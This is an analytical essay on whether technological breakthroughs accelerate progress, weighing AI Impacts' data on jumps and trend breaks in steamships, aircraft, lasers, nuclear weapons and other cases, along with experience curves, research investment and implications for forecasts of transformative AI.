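# Do technological breakthroughs cause progress to accelerate?

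## What does it mean to say that breakthroughs accelerate progress?

Technological progress is improvement in what people can do with their tools and methods. Much of it can be measured, as when ships cross an ocean in fewer days, lamps grow brighter, or a calculation costs less. Researchers who plot such measurements over decades often find that progress is steady, usually at a constant percentage a year. Sometimes the rate rises and stays higher. One explanation is that somebody made a breakthrough, by demonstrating an important new capability or a device that works on a new principle, and improvements then came faster.

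Rick Korzekwa offered that explanation in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), as one of four patterns he had noticed at AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of artificial intelligence. He wrote that major advances do not always accelerate progress, but "seem to be one of the major causes of accelerated progress". His examples include steamships and lasers, and he named computer hardware as an obvious counterexample.

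He hedged the claim heavily, saying that he had searched for some counterexamples but had made no serious effort to analyse the patterns statistically. He thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong. His sample was also skewed, because most of the technologies in it had started as candidates for an AI Impacts study of sudden leaps. Members of the public had suggested many of them, and the study favoured technologies with a clear measure of progress. The claim is therefore his considered impression after years with the data, not a measured result.

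Korzekwa defines an advance as a discrete event in which somebody demonstrates a new capability or builds a device that demonstrates a new principle of operation. An advance is major if it brings an important capability or marks a clear turning point in how civilisation solves problems. Flight, the telegraph, nuclear weapons, the laser, penicillin and the transistor all qualify. He excludes most record-breaking ships and towers because their builders had the means and the wish to build big and used existing methods. He also excludes instruments that have so far served only scientists, such as gravitational-wave detectors.

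He defines faster progress as a shorter doubling time, where doubling time is how long a measure takes to double at its current rate of growth. This is a demanding standard, because a breakthrough can produce much better machines without meeting it. If performance doubles every ten years both before and after the breakthrough, progress has not accelerated.

### Jumps and accelerations

AI Impacts had already spent years on a related question, how often progress suddenly jumps ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls such a jump a discontinuity. The size of a jump is expressed in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. This calculation doesn't cover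 what happens after the jump, when progress may immediately return to two units a year.

An acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress that outlasts the event. One equation separates it from a jump:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − t₀)D

Here y is the logarithm of performance, t is time, and t₀ is the date of the breakthrough. D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The steady trend starts at a and has slope b. The coefficient c is the jump, a one-time rise in the line. The coefficient d is the change in slope, which is an acceleration if d is positive and a slowdown if it is negative. In either case t₀ is a trend break, a date at which the slope changes. A breakthrough can bring a jump, an acceleration, both, or neither.

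Epidemiologists use the same equation to judge, for example, whether a smoking ban reduced hospital admissions. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a tutorial on the method, extends the earlier trend past the date of the intervention to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the intervention. For a breakthrough, this estimate is the line a + bt continued past t₀. It can mislead, since other events at about the same time may also change the trend.

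If a measure doubles every two years, b is ½ with logarithms to base 2. A breakthrough in year 0 could either cause a one-off fourfold jump (c = 2, d = 0) or cut the doubling time to one year (c = 0, d = ½).

| Years after the breakthrough | Old trend continues | Fourfold jump, old doubling time | No jump, doubling time of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
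| 10 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |

For the first four years, the jump looks like the bigger event. It immediately puts the measure four years ahead of the old trend, and that lead stays the same. (AI Impacts records only jumps of ten years or more, so it would not include this one.) The acceleration gives no immediate lead, but it puts the measure another year ahead every year, so after a decade the lead is ten years.

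The coefficient c measures the jump at the breakthrough only if D is multiplied by (t − t₀). The tutorial's printed equation multiplied D by t alone, an error corrected in Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020). Suppose the clock starts twenty years before the breakthrough, and the only change is that the doubling time falls from two years to one. The faulty equation then gives c = −10, which a careless reader would take for a thousandfold drop in performance on the day of the breakthrough. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of research on drug use, found that of 60 studies that reported their model and interpreted its coefficients, 15 misread the jump in this way.

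Sparse data can also make an acceleration look like a jump. If we measured the accelerating technology in the table only once a decade, the first reading after the breakthrough would be 1,024 instead of the 32 expected from the old trend. By AI Impacts' method, that would count as a ten-year jump, although no jump took place. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. Some of the overlap may be real, but some of the apparent jumps may be just the first measurements taken after an acceleration began. Grace describes one of the oldest cases, the Egyptian pyramids, as basically a change in the growth rate, with the jump as its beginning.

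AI Impacts guarded against the opposite error of treating every jump as the start of a new era. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers generally adopted a faster trend only after two surprising points in a row.

### The choice of scale

The equation uses the logarithm of performance because constant percentage growth looks like acceleration on a linear scale. The measure that doubles every two years gains 1 unit in the first two years of the decade and 16 units in the last two. It gains more than five times as much in the five years after any event in year five as in the five years before, even if the event has nothing to do with the technology. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line, with the same slope before and after the event.

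Some trends curve upward even on a logarithmic scale. For example, AI Impacts compared the size of the British Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 with a linear or exponential trend, and counted eleven jumps in one measure of size and six in another. Neither measure had a jump of ten years or more when compared with a hyperbola. The doubling time keeps shrinking along a hyperbola, so a shorter doubling time is a continuation of the existing trend, and no particular invention is needed to explain it. Korzekwa raises a similar doubt about one of his own examples, telecommunications, because its record over more than 150 years also fits a curve that steepens throughout.

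A claim of acceleration therefore needs a named measure, a scale and an earlier trend. The choice of measure matters because one machine could easily change the slope of one measure without changing others. For cotton gins alone, the AI Impacts researchers listed candidates including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, and the number of injuries.

### Two readings of "major cause"

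Korzekwa's claim could be about how many breakthroughs are followed by faster progress, or about how many accelerations were caused by a breakthrough. He answers the first question in a heading, "Progress often happens more quickly following a major advancement". The phrase "one of the major causes" concerns the second question, and the two answers can differ widely.

Statisticians know this distinction from medicine and the courts. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who separated the effects of causes from the causes of effects and thought the causes of effects were much harder to study. The paper uses the example of a good clinical trial in which 30% of headaches vanish within half an hour with aspirin and 12% vanish without it. Most people who take aspirin still have a headache after half an hour, but if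 Ann took one and her headache went, the aspirin is probably the reason. Of every 30 people who recover after taking it, at most about 12 would have recovered anyway, so the probability that aspirin was the cause is at least 18 in 30, or 60%. In general, this lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the recovery rate with the drug divided by the rate without it.

The same can hold for technology. Imagine a historian who examines 40 breakthroughs and finds that progress accelerated after 12 of them. The historian also finds 3 accelerations that did not follow a breakthrough, for a total of 15. Only 30% of the breakthroughs were followed by an acceleration, but 80% of the accelerations followed a breakthrough. It would then be true both that breakthroughs usually don't speed up progress and that accelerations usually follow breakthroughs.

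Neither share shows that breakthroughs caused anything. For that the historian also needs the periods in which no breakthrough occurred, and the answer turns on how many of those there were:

| | Accelerated | Did not accelerate | Total | Share that accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods after a breakthrough | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Other periods, if there were 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30% |
| Other periods, if there were 100 | 3 | 97 | 100 | 3% |

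The 30% and the 80% are the same whether there were ten periods without a breakthrough or a hundred. If there were ten, progress accelerated just as often without a breakthrough as with one, so we would expect the same 12 accelerations even if the breakthroughs had made no difference. If there were a hundred, progress accelerated ten times as often with a breakthrough as without one, and the formula from the aspirin trial gives a probability of at least 90% that any given one of the 12 would not have happened without the breakthrough.

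Even the favourable case assumes that the two kinds of period were otherwise alike, which we have reason to doubt. Another of Korzekwa's four patterns is that rapid or accelerating progress usually comes before a major advance. He suggests war as a possible cause, since it raises interest in all kinds of explosives. A war could then cause both the breakthrough and the faster progress after it.

Most of the evidence in his essay comes from one cell of this table, breakthroughs that were followed by faster progress, which he contrasts with computer hardware. These cases show that the pattern occurs, but they can't establish either share, because he did not count the breakthroughs that weren't followed by faster progress or the accelerations that began without a breakthrough.

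Both shares also depend on how a breakthrough is defined. If small advances count, almost every acceleration will come shortly after one, but almost none of the advances will be followed by an acceleration. Korzekwa expects to respond to new evidence by narrowing the class of advances. That is reasonable if he can define the narrower class without looking at what came afterwards. If he counts only advances after which progress sped up, the claim that breakthroughs accelerate progress becomes true by definition.

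We also have to choose what "without the breakthrough" means, and data alone can't settle that. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, ahead of several competitors who were pursuing other designs. If we remove only Maiman, a rival might well have built one a little later, in which case his success brought the laser forward only slightly. Removing the laser altogether would instead leave arc lamps and explosive flashes as the comparison. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about lawsuits against tobacco companies, where the choice of counterfactual is partly a matter of policy. The second comparison is the natural one for the claim about breakthroughs, because that claim concerns how a new method changes the pace of progress, regardless of who invents it.

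### Why forecasters of AI ask

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version includes AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology on that scale, and AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs of 2016 at a similar cost. Readers tended to picture something smaller, so Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or either world war did. The definition is still loose, and *The Transformative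 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a "comparable" change would be.

Forecasters of transformative AI care about acceleration because it changes their predicted dates. Performance 1,024 times today's is twenty years away if it doubles every two years, but ten years away if it doubles every year. They also care about the cause, because a speed-up that AI itself produces could lead to further speed-ups. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts for an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers into 2027. This followed an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Outsiders cannot check most of the data behind that estimate because Anthropic redacted the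 most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

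## What does the history of technology show?

Korzekwa bases his claim on four cases in which a new method changed how people crossed the Atlantic, sent messages, made explosives or produced intense light. The doubling times in this table are his or are calculated from his figures. AI Impacts measured the jumps that came with each new method.

| New method | Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Jump |
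|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships | Speed across the Atlantic | about 300 years | about 50 years | none found |
| Aircraft | Speed across the Atlantic | about 50 years | under 20 years | 351 years |
| Optical fibre | Data rate × distance | 6 years | 2 years | 27 years or none |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per unit of mass | about 380 years | about 18 months | about 7,000 years |
| Laser | Peak light intensity | about 10 years | 6 months | none of ten years or more |

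Steam made Atlantic crossing speeds grow faster but did not cause a sudden jump. The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and AI Impacts found no steamship ten years ahead of trend until the Oregon in 1884, more than forty years after regular steam service began. The estimate that speeds doubled every 50 years under steam looks sound. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives crossing times of more than 10 days in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s, which is roughly the same pace. The estimate of 300 years for sail is less certain. For most of the period between Columbus and 1841, AI Impacts relied on a database of slave ships in which only three voyages set records, all so fast that the researchers suspected errors.

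Aircraft brought both a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings and faster growth afterward. John Alcock and Arthur Brown, who made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record speed then rose to 288 knots by 1945 and 1,569 knots by 1974, doubling about every 14 years.

The size of the 1919 jump depends partly on what is measured. Grace points out that no aircraft could compete for the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, and with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Aircraft then improved faster than ships for sixteen years, and all of that progress appeared in the Atlantic record on one day. If the record is for carrying a military payload instead of a passenger,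 there is another jump of about 500 years in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile.

Korzekwa measures progress in telecommunications by multiplying a link's data rate by the distance it covers. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), the best copper cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second but needed a repeater to boost the signal about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second but could go up to 10 kilometres between repeaters. Fibre therefore had a lower data rate than copper but a higher product of rate and distance, 450 against 274. That is an improvement of less than a factor of two, and AI Impacts equates a factor of two with about six years of progress at the old rate.

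The 27-year jump in the table comes from a historical chart that seems to leave out the best copper cables and the earliest fibres. The figure also depends on the assumption that growth before fibre was steadily exponential. The steepening curve that AI Impacts prefers shows no jump as large as ten years and leaves no separate acceleration to explain.

The switch to fibre also didn't visibly change the growth in total capacity of transatlantic cables, which AI Impacts treats as a single exponential trend from 1956 to 2018. Growth sped up between 1996 and 2001, long after the switch, and then stagnated for about 15 years. The researchers suspect that heavy investment during the dot-com bubble was responsible. In January 2023 they added a warning that the study contains uncorrected errors. They thought these probably didn't affect the conclusion about jumps, but didn't say whether they affected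 the growth rates.

Explosives are the clearest case of a jump and an acceleration together, if the measure is energy per unit of mass. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while the best chemical explosives released about twice as much as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend. By 1960, the best nuclear weapons released about a thousand times more energy for their weight than the first ones. These later weapons were hydrogen bombs, which also use nuclear fusion, so the acceleration came from at least two breakthroughs.

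The first nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 prices. The same energy from a Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if we divide the whole cost of the Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs. (The comparison favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.) Costs later fell far, to about $400 a ton in a 2013 American plan to build 3,000 weapons. But AI Impacts found no long series of prices from before 1945, so we can't tell whether this fall was faster than earlier progress.

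AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the two measures differ because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most. There are many small improvements to find, so progress on those measures may be smoother. Buyers of explosives care more about cost than weight, although weight matters a good deal when an aircraft has to carry the bomb.

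The one large jump in the intensity of artificial light came before the laser. To photograph implosions, Manhattan Project scientists set off explosives inside argon gas, heating it to about 25,000 kelvin, some five times the temperature of an arc lamp. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* dates this argon flash to 1943 and puts it about 1,000 years ahead of trend. The first laser, in 1960, was too dim to produce a spot that its makers could photograph for publication. It was not a jump relative to the faster trend that AI Impacts uses for the period after the argon flash.

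Intensity then rose extremely fast, but estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on the period measured. Korzekwa's ten-year doubling time before the laser covers 1800 to 1945 and so includes the argon flash. AI Impacts' earlier trend starts with a burning glass in 424 BC and grows by 0.4% a year, a doubling time of more than 170 years. For the first fifteen years after the laser, Korzekwa gives a doubling time of six months and the AI Impacts study gives four. Under either estimate, much of the acceleration was temporary, because the study also gives an average doubling time of one year over roughly five decades, or about 50 doublings. If four months is right, 45 of those doublings came in the first fifteen years, and the pace afterwards was not much faster than before the laser. If six months is right, 30 came in the first fifteen years, and intensity went on doubling about every two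 years.

The published growth rates since 1943 don't agree either. AI Impacts gives 190% a year and Grace gives 90%. Hers must be closer, because 190% a year until 2008 would have multiplied intensity by about 10³⁰, but the best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as an argon flash. Korzekwa estimated many of the underlying intensities himself, and no other researcher checked them. Few inventors were trying to raise peak intensity before the laser. Photographers, for example, wanted flashes that were short, safe and easy to repeat. A series based on those qualities might look quite different.

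### The search for jumps

The four cases come from AI Impacts' wider investigation of jumps, which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to chess programs. To calculate the earlier rate of progress, the researchers chose a stretch of past data that looked linear or exponential and took the average rate between its first and last points, instead of fitting a line through all of them (AI Impacts, 2019).

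A technological jump can be measured by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and superconductors give a simple example. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists have been looking for ones that work at warmer temperatures since 1911. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one worked at about 90. At the old rate, that 60-kelvin gain would have taken 146 years. It took one year, so the jump is about 145 years. AI Impacts gives 140, and the difference is probably due to the rounded temperatures used here.

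The result depends on the choice of earlier rate. After the 1987 discovery, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, the same 60 kelvin gain would have taken only about ten years.

In total, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of these were worth at least a century. The 88 jumps occurred in 20 of the 38 trends and came from 63 events, since one event can affect several trends. Many of the earlier trends were so short or noisy that a departure from them means little. Grace therefore judged which jumps were robust, meaning that they fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced a robust jump of at least a century:

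- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- the superconductor of 1987

On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. The rest came from smaller steps, or from jumps that could not be judged because the trend before them was too unclear.

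Several of these events would not count as breakthroughs under Korzekwa's definition, and some led to very little further progress. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be good. It ran at a loss, and Grace reports that about forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger on many measures. In about a century, the Egyptians built five pyramids that raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

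Elsewhere, the pace did change. AI Impacts and its collected case summaries give these rates:

| Trend | Nearby event | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |
| Superconducting temperature | Ceramic of 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled car | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
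| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Longest bridge span | None clear, around 1826 | 0.25 feet a year | 35 feet a year |

Books give the best evidence of a lasting change in doubling time, although the data have only one point every fifty or a hundred years. The land speed record accelerated without any jump equal to ten years of progress, at least when the researchers compared each record with the trend across all of them. The change in the airspeed record came with the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental aircraft that was far from the first jet, so it did not coincide with the introduction of jet engines. For bridges, the researchers could find no clear turning point, even though the rate in feet per year rose more than a hundredfold, a pattern that steady percentage growth would also produce.

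Some famous inventions changed the pace very little on the measures AI Impacts examined. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. But American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin as after it, and people went on using other methods for at least sixty years. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have come into wide use. Among patients who took the treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug it replaced. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant to take, which would make treatment more common but would not appear in a measure of effectiveness.

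### Cases chosen because they looked abrupt

The main weakness of this evidence is its skewed sample. AI Impacts was looking for technologies whose progress might have jumped, and offered a bounty for suggestions in 2015, so a technology that improved smoothly for a century was unlikely to attract attention. AI Impacts acknowledges this and describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends.

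A search for jumps will also turn up an unusual number of accelerations, because sharp changes in pace so often coincided with jumps. The choice of measures may make this problem worse. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in the other 22. She noted that product features might really be more prone to jumps, or that the researchers might have found more jumps in them because they were easier to measure.

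One reader of Korzekwa's essay objected that his sample relied too heavily on the search for jumps, and so left out important technologies that developed gradually, such as guns and mobile phones. Korzekwa largely agreed and added that some of his examples, including penicillin and the Haber process for making fertiliser, had turned out not to be jumps.

Nuño Sempere, whose independent study of ship sizes AI Impacts credits, tried to avoid this bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, assuming its editors had not chosen them for advancing abruptly. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself whether its progress had ever jumped. He concluded that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't.

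He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies in the sample. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would count as large and robust if somebody studied them as thoroughly as AI Impacts had. That leaves 4 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. AI Impacts' own findings give his guess some support. It had investigated eight of his technologies, nearly all of which he had rated as plausible big jumps, and found jumps in three, all large and robust.

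Sempere also estimated how long it takes for a big jump to happen. He left out printing, which jumped in the fifteenth century, and measured the wait for each of the other eleven big jumps from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The average wait was 88 years, from which he inferred that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year.

His sample is fairer, but his measurements are much weaker. For example, he notes that a glass-blowing machine of 1905 could make 17,280 bottles in a day with two-man crews, while six men and boys working by hand made 2,880. That is a sixfold gain in output, but we can't judge the pace of progress from it without figures for earlier and later years. He also warns that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. His categories vary greatly in breadth, from robotics to condoms, so some had many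 more opportunities to jump than others.

More importantly for Korzekwa's claim, Sempere counted jumps, not accelerations, so we can only guess roughly how common accelerations would be in a fairer sample. He estimates that large, robust jumps are about a quarter as common as they are in AI Impacts' sample. Sharp changes in pace occurred in 39% of AI Impacts' trends. If these were overrepresented to the same degree, about one technology in ten would have one. The true share could be a good deal higher, because an acceleration can begin without a jump, and the search for jumps would have overrepresented such accelerations less.

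### Measures chosen after the event

A different reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on Korzekwa's essay. If we can wait until after an invention to choose the measure, the window and the timescale, this reader argued, we can find a smooth curve through any invention, so finding one proves nothing. Nuclear weapons look ordinary in explosive power per dollar, but they shaped the world after 1945 because nuclear reactions release about a million times more energy for their mass than chemical ones. A forecaster in the early twentieth century could have learned this from the measured masses of atoms, which show how much energy fission can release, but not from the rate at which conventional explosives were improving.

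Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law. He thought nuclear weapons were an exception with a clear explanation. The Hiroshima bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason not to start with a crude version and improve it by trial and error. He argued that the laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier lights, but the first one was of little use because experiments were cheap and nobody needed it to be useful straight away.

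This is a reasonable defence of another of his patterns, that the first version of a technology is almost always poor, but it doesn't answer the objection about acceleration. Someone who is free to choose the measure can pick one that shows acceleration as easily as one that shows steady progress. For example, data rate multiplied by distance appears to accelerate with fibre, but the capacity of transatlantic cables does not. Korzekwa's essay gives only the measure that shows acceleration. The underlying AI Impacts studies are more informative because they report both measures for fibre, and both energy and cost for explosives.

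The objection is less damaging to the other cases. Speed is an obvious measure of an Atlantic crossing, and each change, from sail to steam and from steam to air, shortened the time it took for speed to double. The laser's acceleration was so large that it would appear in any plausible choice of window, although peak intensity was not the quality most people wanted in a lamp.

### How far the record supports the claim

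Progress sped up after steamships, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers, printing and ceramic superconductors, but not after Whitney's cotton gin, penicillin or computer hardware. We don't know how common such acceleration is, because nobody has drawn up a list of breakthroughs in advance and checked what happened after each.

Korzekwa's claim that breakthroughs are one of the major causes of accelerated progress appears to fare better. Of the five changes of pace in the table above, those in books, superconductors and land speed each happened around the time a new method appeared. However, the way the sample was selected partly explains this agreement. People mostly suggested inventions to AI Impacts, so most accelerations in the sample were likely to have happened around the time of an invention. The surge in cable capacity during the dot-com bubble was included only because the researchers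 were looking at fibre. A fair count would start with trends chosen without inventions in mind, find every lasting change of pace, and only then look for a breakthrough before each one.

The evidence is stronger for some individual cases, especially the laser. Before the laser, people made more intense light mainly by making something hotter. AI Impacts found little improvement in such light sources in the sixty years after the argon flash, while lasers became many orders of magnitude brighter. Without the laser, the record for light intensity would probably have stayed close to its 1943 level.

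## How could a breakthrough make later progress faster?

Laser intensity grew fastest in the fifteen years after 1960. Korzekwa suggests that short spurts like this happen because the first version of a technology leaves many improvements undone. Inventors who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the few qualities it requires, often at the expense of others. To get a First World War bomber across the Atlantic, for example, designers had to maximise its range, even if it could no longer carry bombs. Engineers can later go back to everything the first version neglected, and they tend to find the easiest improvements first.

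A new machine might have 20 possible improvements, each of which would raise its performance by 25%. If engineers find a quarter of the remaining improvements each year, performance triples in the first year but rises by only about 9% in the tenth. All 20 together would multiply performance by about 87. The speed-up therefore lasts only until the improvements run out, and it should be bigger when the first version is cruder, because more is left to improve.

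Nuclear weapons don't fit this explanation well. Designers on the Manhattan Project solved many practical problems before their first test, so they should have left fewer easy improvements than most inventors do. Yet in less than ten years the weapons went from bulky devices of 25 kilotons to artillery shells of 15 kilotons and bombs of 25 megatons. The biggest bombs relied on fusion, a second breakthrough that made a new set of improvements possible. An acceleration that lasts for generations may need several such breakthroughs. Korzekwa isn't sure that easy improvements can explain long accelerations such as the one that came with steam power.

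### Learning from production

Manufacturers also improve a product by making it. The experience curve is the regularity that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = aQ^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units made so far, C is the cost of the latest one, a is the cost of the first, and b measures how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, cost falls by 20% with each doubling.

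A new product's cumulative output doubles very quickly at first. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units a year, the first unit costs $100, and each doubling cuts the cost per unit by 20%.

| Period | Units made by the end | Doublings in the period | Cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | about 10 | $10.80 |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | 1 | $8.70 |
| Years 3–4 | 4,000 | 1 | $6.90 |
| Years 5–8 | 8,000 | 1 | $5.50 |
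| Years 9–16 | 16,000 | 1 | $4.40 |

The cost falls by 89% in the first year and by 59% over the next fifteen. If the factory had already made a million units, it would need another thousand years at the same pace to double that total.

Much of this early learning may not appear in the record of the best available technology. If the established product costs $10, the new one is more expensive until the factory has made about 1,280 units. By then its cumulative output has doubled more than ten times, and anyone tracking only the cheapest product on the market will have missed all of those doublings.

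The table assumes constant output, but sales of a successful product usually grow. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what happens if cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate r, so that Q = Q₀e^(rt). Substituting this into the experience curve gives

C = aQ₀^(−b)e^(−brt)

Cost now falls at the constant rate br. For example, if cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year as long as output keeps growing at that pace.

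A new product therefore improves quickly at first and then at a steadier rate. Suppose its annual output doubles every three years. Because cumulative output starts at zero, it grows at twice its eventual rate after three years, and a seventh faster than that eventual rate after nine. For a lasting acceleration, b times r must be higher for the new technology than for the old. Atlantic crossing speeds, for example, doubled about six times as fast under steam as under sail. If experience helped equally under both, cumulative steam voyages would have had to grow about six times as fast as cumulative sailing voyages. Korzekwa proposed checking the numbers of ships or voyages against an experience curve, but had not done so.

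Sahal's result also makes it hard to tell whether production itself lowers costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They fitted each rule to the data up to a given year and used it to predict later costs. The experience curve did best, but a steady trend in time did almost as well. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the steepness of each experience curve closely matched Sahal's formula. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the same match in 51 products when they compared yearly changes instead of levels.

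When both series are this smooth, costs may be falling for reasons unrelated to production, or lower prices may be raising sales. Wartime production offers a better test because governments order weapons when they need them, not just when prices fall. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study based on patents, cites an analysis of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and a separate trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

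The predicted burst also depends on restarting the count of units at zero. If we count steamships together with all earlier ships, the arrival of steam barely changes cumulative output or the predicted rate of progress. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 areas of technology, concludes that experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory, while a steady trend better describes longer histories in which designs change. Breakthroughs bring such changes, so the experience curve explains how a new product gets cheaper better than it explains a lasting acceleration in a whole field.

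### Money and people

Some of the progress that seems to come from production experience may come from investment. Lafond and colleagues cite the argument that a firm with growing sales expects further growth, and so has more reason to pay for research. A breakthrough can give a whole industry the same incentive by showing that there is money to be made.

Hybrid corn is a well-documented example. Breeders produce it by crossing selected inbred lines, and the best hybrids yield more than ordinary corn. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) describes how American agricultural experiment stations received more money for research once the method began to succeed, and released new hybrids almost every year. In one district of the Iowa corn trials, the number of producers entering hybrid seed rose from 5 in 1935 to 27 in 1938 and 50 in 1941. Over roughly the same period, the share of Iowa's corn land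 planted with hybrids rose from 6% to 90%.

The key invention in hybrid corn came from Connecticut, but seed producers began commercial development in the heart of the Corn Belt because the most farmers would buy seed there (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Investment that depends on expected profits can also disappear when expectations change, as investment in undersea cables did after the dot-com boom.

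The speed-up may end even if the funding continues. The number of seed producers in the Iowa district rose tenfold in six years, but it peaked in 1941. If improvements get harder to find, even a larger research effort will produce gradually slower progress unless it keeps growing. New researchers may also come from other fields and slow progress there, so a breakthrough could accelerate one technology without accelerating technology as a whole.

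### Better ways of doing research

Some breakthroughs make research more productive. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", because it gave breeders a procedure they could use repeatedly. They pollinate each corn plant with its own pollen, repeating this over at least four years and discarding poor plants along the way. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated ones restores vigour, and some crosses are much better than the original corn.

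G. H. Shull proposed growing hybrid corn from inbred plants in 1908, but the seed was expensive because it had to grow on the weak inbred plants. In 1918 a researcher at the Connecticut experiment station suggested crossing two hybrids with each other, which made seed production practical. Breeders still had to develop separate hybrids for each locality. Good hybrids, which yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, became available in the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but in the South only in the mid-1940s. A single method thus produced many local improvements over several decades. In *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, Evenson and Kislev (2005) apply the same idea to the new crop varieties that later spread through developing countries.

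The effect can be much wider if a breakthrough is useful in many industries. Economists call such a breakthrough a general-purpose technology. Each improvement in it makes research more productive in the industries that use it, because they can build their own inventions around it. The benefits can take a long time to arrive, as they did with electric power, the standard example.

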